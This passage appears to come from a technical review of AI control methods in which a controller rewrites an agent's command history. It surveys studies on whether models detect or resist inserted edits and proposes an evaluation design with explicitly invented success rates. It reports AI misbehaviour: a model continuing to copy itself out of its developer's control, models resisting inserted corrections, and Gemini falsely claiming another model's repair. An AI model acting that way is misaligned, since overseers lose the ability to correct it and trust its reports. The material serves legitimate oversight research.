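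When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the 14 models at telling replaced messages from originals. Given one of each, it would rate the replaced message as more suspicious about 80% of the time. However, it almost never raised the subject without being asked.

A model can respond very differently to an inserted reply depending on whether it is asked about it. In one conversation, a user was talking about a Holocaust denier, and the researchers swapped in a reply about LangChain. When asked how likely it was that somebody had inserted this reply, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 100 out of 100. When asked only to continue, it ignored the reply and went back to the user's problem.

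An evaluator therefore can't conclude from an agent's silence that it didn't notice an edit. But this evidence comes from chats, where an odd message has few consequences. An agent that deletes a directory and then finds it still there has a practical reason to investigate, so agents may comment more often after an execution-only edit.

Models sometimes object to the content of an inserted message. In another of the paper's tests, Opus 4.5 took over transcripts of agents misbehaving and criticised the earlier actions, unprompted, in about 48% of cases. Most other models did so in fewer than 10%. Calling an action wrong is different from saying that somebody else took it, and a model has less to object to when the inserted command is safer than the original.

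### Changed behaviour

A model can also return to its own preference without remarking on the text that contradicts it, which Wang, Mahajan and colleagues call resistance. In 28% of cases where the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual answer but did not identify the reply as foreign when asked. In another 4%, it identified the reply as foreign but kept the inserted answer.

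Resistance depended mainly on what the text argued for. In all eight models, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when the text supported it. Having another model reword the text made almost no difference. If this carries over to commands, a controller that imitates the agent's style may hide a replacement but won't stop the agent from returning to its plan. The disk agent could read that it removed the compressed logs, decide that this was too cautious, and propose deleting the whole directory again.

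The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and the conduct of AI systems. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell to 53%. It blamed the question or called the earlier answer its own mistake, such as overthinking. The inserted position was usually worse than the model's own, whereas a controller inserts something better. An agent might accept the correction if it had proposed a deletion carelessly, but an agent that wanted the deletion for a reason might resist the correction as firmly as Opus resisted the inserted positions. These experiments don't test that.

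A replacement could also make later steps less predictable. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens and low when it is confident:

*H* = −Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*<sub>v</sub> log *p*<sub>v</sub>

Here *p*<sub>v</sub> is the probability of token *v*. They had five open-weight models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written itself. They also added single tokens to a text and found that unlikely tokens made the next prediction less certain. If *S* = −log *p* is the surprise of the added token and Δ*H* is the change in entropy, then approximately

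Δ*H*/*H* = *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + β

where *a* and β are constants estimated from the data. A substitute command with a tiny *M*(*u′* | *h*, *r*) contains at least one very surprising token, so the agent's next tokens may vary more from run to run. The researchers tested simple chats. An agent's history is already full of file contents and command output that the model didn't write, and the effect may be weaker there.

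*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) provides more direct evidence about altered reasoning. It tested 15 open-weight reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on problems that each model could solve. Li and Goyal cut off a model's reasoning partway and inserted the beginning of the model's own reasoning about a different problem. On average, the models then solved 74.9% of the maths problems and 59.1% of the coding problems.

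Ability didn't predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest of the 15 models at maths, recovered on 33.4% of the problems that all the models could normally solve, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered on 98.4%.

This matters for operators who rewrite an open-weight agent's reasoning, but it is close to a worst case because the inserted text was about a different problem. "The compressed old ones can go", by contrast, is on topic and leads to the command that follows.

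### Whole agent runs

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also tested transcripts with tool calls. They used 500 synthetic runs in which an agent misbehaves, for instance by sabotaging research. Each model took over near the end, wrote one message, and then had to say whether the earlier actions were its own. Opus 4.5 said they were not in 88% of cases. The researchers had no runs in which Opus had actually misbehaved like this, so they couldn't tell whether it recognized that the actions weren't its own or was unwilling to admit to misbehavior.

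Ordinary coding runs allow a fairer comparison. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, Opus 4.5 had to tell its own runs from those of other companies' models. Its balanced accuracy was 80% when it was told that messages might have been inserted and 54% when it wasn't. GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 42% respectively. Both models judged complete runs, which contain far more evidence of another author than one changed command does.

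Some of that evidence came from the testing software and had nothing to do with authorship. When Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework, reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it could add tags that appeared in the request but not in the transcript that people viewed. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing them changed its attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. Evaluators should compare the raw requests from edited and unedited runs, because a controller that rebuilds a message can leave similar traces.

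Success also misled Gemini 2.5 Pro about which actions were its own. It claimed a working repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process. Such a model may be more likely to see a substituted command as foreign if the command fails.

The same paper cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports that once the model believed it had begun to copy itself out of Anthropic's control, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to a past instance of itself. This tendency could help a controller, since an agent that continues what it seems to have begun may also continue from a safer command. Newer models are at least less willing to continue misbehaviour. In the 500 misbehaving runs, GPT-5.2 avoided continuing it about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

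### Continuing from another model's steps

In a handover, the agent has to build on a step that a different model took. The group that maintains the SWE-bench benchmark tried an extreme version of this in August 2025 (SWE-bench, 2025). It had its small coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, choose between two models at random at each step, so each model continued from a mixture of its own steps and the other's.

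| Models | Solved by the mixture, of 50 | Solved by each alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32 and 33 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32 and 29 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 20 | 32 and 16 |

When GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 strictly alternated steps on all 500 tasks, they solved 333, again more than either did alone. This is stronger evidence than the lead of six tasks in 50, which could be luck. Steps by another capable model evidently don't always disrupt an agent.

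The agent writes its commands as ordinary text rather than through the models' tool-calling interfaces, so the experiment is closest to handover with a plain-text history. That history was accurate except about who had written each step. Every command in it had run, and neither model was given a plan that the record contradicted.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found a clear drop in performance when the two models differ in strength. They used the same agent, this time with tool calls, and switched models once during each run. The second model received either the full history or only the task and a note that a previous agent had worked on it. In both cases, the first model's file edits remained in place. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

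| Switch | First model alone | Second model alone | Switch with full history | Switch without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8 | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

A stronger model that took over from a weaker one made up less than half of the difference between them. Sol scored 12 points higher without Luna's history, and the edited files were the same either way, so the history itself lowered Sol's score. When weaker models took over from a stronger one, they did better if they could read its work.

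A weaker trusted model usually writes the replacement step and a stronger agent continues, which is the direction of handover that hurts performance. Replacing one step should do much less harm than these switches did, because Opus and Sol inherited everything the weaker model had done so far, including its mistakes in the files, and had to finish the job. The loss also varied with the task. When Sol took over from Luna on a set of difficult web searches, it recovered about 96% of the performance difference between the two models.

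It's unclear how much hidden reasoning passed from one model to the other. Ganz and colleagues kept the first model's reasoning in the full history, but they translated the history into each API's own format.

Two studies of readable reasoning are relevant to whether a controller should pass on the trusted model's thinking as well as its command. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) cut off one model's reasoning about a maths problem and had another model continue it. A model of similar or lesser ability in the same family could often use a strong model's partial argument. Li and Goyal gave models the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning on maths problems that the weaker models almost never solved alone. Even with this opening, no model solved more than 9.2% of the problems shared by all the models.

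The two results are compatible. A model can follow an argument it could nearly have produced, but a good start doesn't give it abilities it lacks. The reasoning behind a narrower `rm` command is simple, so passing it on, where the API allows that, should do little harm, though neither study tested tool calls.

### Losing earlier reasoning

A controller often has to remove the agent's reasoning to make an edit consistent. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, measured how much losing reasoning can harm performance. They ran eight open-weight models on up to 794 tool-calling tasks, each with two to eight user turns. In one condition the models kept all their reasoning, and in another they lost the reasoning from earlier turns but kept every call and result.

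| Model | Success with reasoning kept | Success with earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Three of these models have 32 billion parameters and only one of them, Baichuan-M2, collapsed, so size doesn't explain the pattern. Its fall almost to zero could mean that it needed the content of its reasoning, or that it just stopped working when the format of its history changed. The experiment doesn't show which, but the damage is the same for a controller either way.

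Behaviour can also change in ways that success rates don't show. In one task, Qwen3-8B took 410 calls to reach the same result after the deletion, up from 6 before. When R1-Distill-14B lost the reasoning from only the first 40% of its turns, the share of its sessions with a repeated identical call rose from 17% to 66%.

Other results suggest that keeping reasoning gives a modest but more consistent benefit. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of about 3% to 5% for Qwen3-8B on the same family of tasks, where Li and colleagues found no clear difference. The set-ups differ, and an effect this small could easily depend on the prompt format.

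*DeepTool* (2026) reports that keeping reasoning between calls improved its own system on all seven benchmarks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that it also gave M2 consistent gains, with the largest in software engineering and long searches. Both teams designed their systems to carry reasoning forward, so it is unsurprising that they perform worse without it.

A controller removes the reasoning from one step, usually in the middle of a turn. In their experiment, Li and colleagues never removed reasoning from the current turn. The disk agent's whole run is a single turn, so it would have kept all its reasoning.

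In a closer test, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026, *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 office, coding, security and web tasks. After each step, they deleted the most predictable 80% of the blocks in that step's reasoning. The average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718.

The effect depended on which reasoning they removed. In controlled tests, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but deleting reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk did not. Later signs of trouble, such as the agent working something out again or making a new plan, appeared in 67% of cases when a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and in 36% when the agent had already put it into code, a file or some other lasting record.

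For the disk agent, this suggests that a controller can safely drop reasoning that only led to the deletion. Dropping reasoning is riskier when it contains a plan for later steps that no message or file records, and a controller can't check for such a plan if it can't read the reasoning. The operator could reduce the risk by having the agent keep its plan in a file.

Editing tool results requires more care than editing reasoning. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) compares the effects of deleting each in two coding agents. When the researchers immediately deleted half of the tokens in tool outputs, 67 runs of one agent got stuck in loops, compared with two to five when they deleted nothing. Deleting reasoning generally did less harm. This favours giving the agent the full, true output of the safer command over trimming the output to hide a mismatch.

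### Separating lost reasoning from the edit

Suppose an evaluator replaces a command, removes the reasoning behind it, and finds that the agent succeeds less often. The agent may have lost a useful plan, or the new command may have set it back. Comparing edited runs with untouched ones can't distinguish these explanations, but the evaluator can add a third group of runs with the original command kept and the same reasoning removed. The design below is a proposal, and all its success rates are invented.

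The evaluator first runs the disk agent in a sandbox until it proposes deleting the log directory. They save the history and a snapshot of the machine, then start every version from that point. A run succeeds if the disk ends up less than 80% full and the application still works.

| Version | Command in the history, which also runs | Reasoning at that step | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
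| A, untouched | Whole directory | Kept | 80% |
| B, reasoning removed | Whole directory | Removed | 74% |
| C, command replaced | `.gz` files only | Removed | 69% |

If *S*<sub>A</sub>, *S*<sub>B</sub> and *S*<sub>C</sub> are the success rates, the total loss splits into two parts:

*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>C</sub> = (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>) + (*S*<sub>B</sub> − *S*<sub>C</sub>)

With the invented numbers, losing the reasoning accounts for 6 of the 11 points lost, and the edit accounts for the other 5. Without version B, the evaluator would have attributed all 11 to the edit.

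The 5 points still combine two effects. The agent may never have written the `.gz` command itself, and that command also frees less space, which leaves more work to do. Another version can separate these effects by replacing the original command with one that is written differently but does the same thing, such as `find /var/log/app -delete; df /var`, again without the reasoning. If this version succeeded 73% of the time, the unfamiliar command would account for 1 point and the smaller deletion for the other 4.

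Where the API allows it, the evaluator can also replace the command and keep the original reasoning. If this version succeeds 71% of the time, keeping the reasoning raises the success rate by 2 points after the edit (from 69% to 71%), compared with 6 points when the command is unchanged. The contradiction between the reasoning and the new command could explain the 4-point difference, but reasoning about the whole directory may also be less useful once the agent has deleted only the archives.

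Differences this small need many runs. With *n* independent runs of each version, the standard error of *S*<sub>B</sub> − *S*<sub>C</sub> is

√[*S*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/*n* + *S*<sub>C</sub>(1 − *S*<sub>C</sub>)/*n*]

With 200 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so an effect of 5 points could be chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,700 runs of each. Starting all the versions from the same saved points should help, because hard and easy cases then affect each version equally. But repeated runs from one saved point aren't independent evidence about agents in general, so the evaluator also needs many different tasks.

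The versions must differ only in the intended way, so the evaluator should remove reasoning from B and C by the same method. With Google's models, for example, the evaluator can use the placeholder signature on both calls. With Anthropic's newest models, the evaluator can remove the reasoning in both versions before the agent has written any more. OpenAI's Chat Completions never returns reasoning to the model, so A and B are identical there and only two versions are left to compare.

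An evaluator who measures only success would miss much of what the earlier experiments found. They should also count how often the agent proposes the original command again, how many calls it makes, and how often it mentions a change without being asked. They should wait until they have scored a run before asking the agent whether somebody altered its history, and they should ask in the untouched runs too, to learn how often it wrongly says yes.
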